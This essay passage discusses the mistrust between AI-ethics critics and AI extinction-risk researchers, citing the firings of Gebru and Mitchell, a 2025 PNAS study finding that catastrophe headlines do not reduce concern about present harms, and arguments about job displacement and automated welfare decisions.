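Distrust between the two sides has a clearer history. Gebru lost her job at Google in December 2020 in a dispute over "Stochastic Parrots", and Mitchell lost hers two months later. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that AI might cause human extinction, while their companies went on building AI. Critics could reasonably suspect that such warnings also advertised the product. That suspicion is less reasonable for Kulveit and colleagues, because they give people a reason to worry even about AI that works exactly as its makers promise, which is unlikely to help sell it.

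Critics also say that warnings about the distant future use up attention and money that people harmed by AI need now. Bareis and colleagues borrow the phrase "wishful worries" for problems that would be nice to have compared with the ones we have. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in a 2025 article in *PNAS*. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat. Those participants became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is fairly strong evidence that such warnings don't reduce the public's concern about present harms. The experiments didn't test whether the warnings divert foundations' budgets or legislators' time, which are more limited than public concern.

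Rivalry over attention also makes less sense when the two sides are worried about the same thing. In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, the blogger jesswhittles observes that few people describe job loss to AI as potentially catastrophic. She wonders whether people concerned about extreme risks see it as somebody else's subject or think it already gets plenty of attention. If she is right, labour researchers and extinction researchers could each leave the other to study the connection between their subjects.

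Many critics may also be silent because they reject the premise that AI will replace nearly all human work. If they think language models only imitate understanding, they have no pressing reason to ask what would happen to elections if it did. This position is coherent, but it has become harder to defend as AI systems have taken on more skilled work. It also leaves part of the argument unanswered. Indiana's welfare office took decisions away from its caseworkers with software that nobody thought was intelligent, and an employer who wrongly believes that AI can do a job may still get rid of the person doing it.
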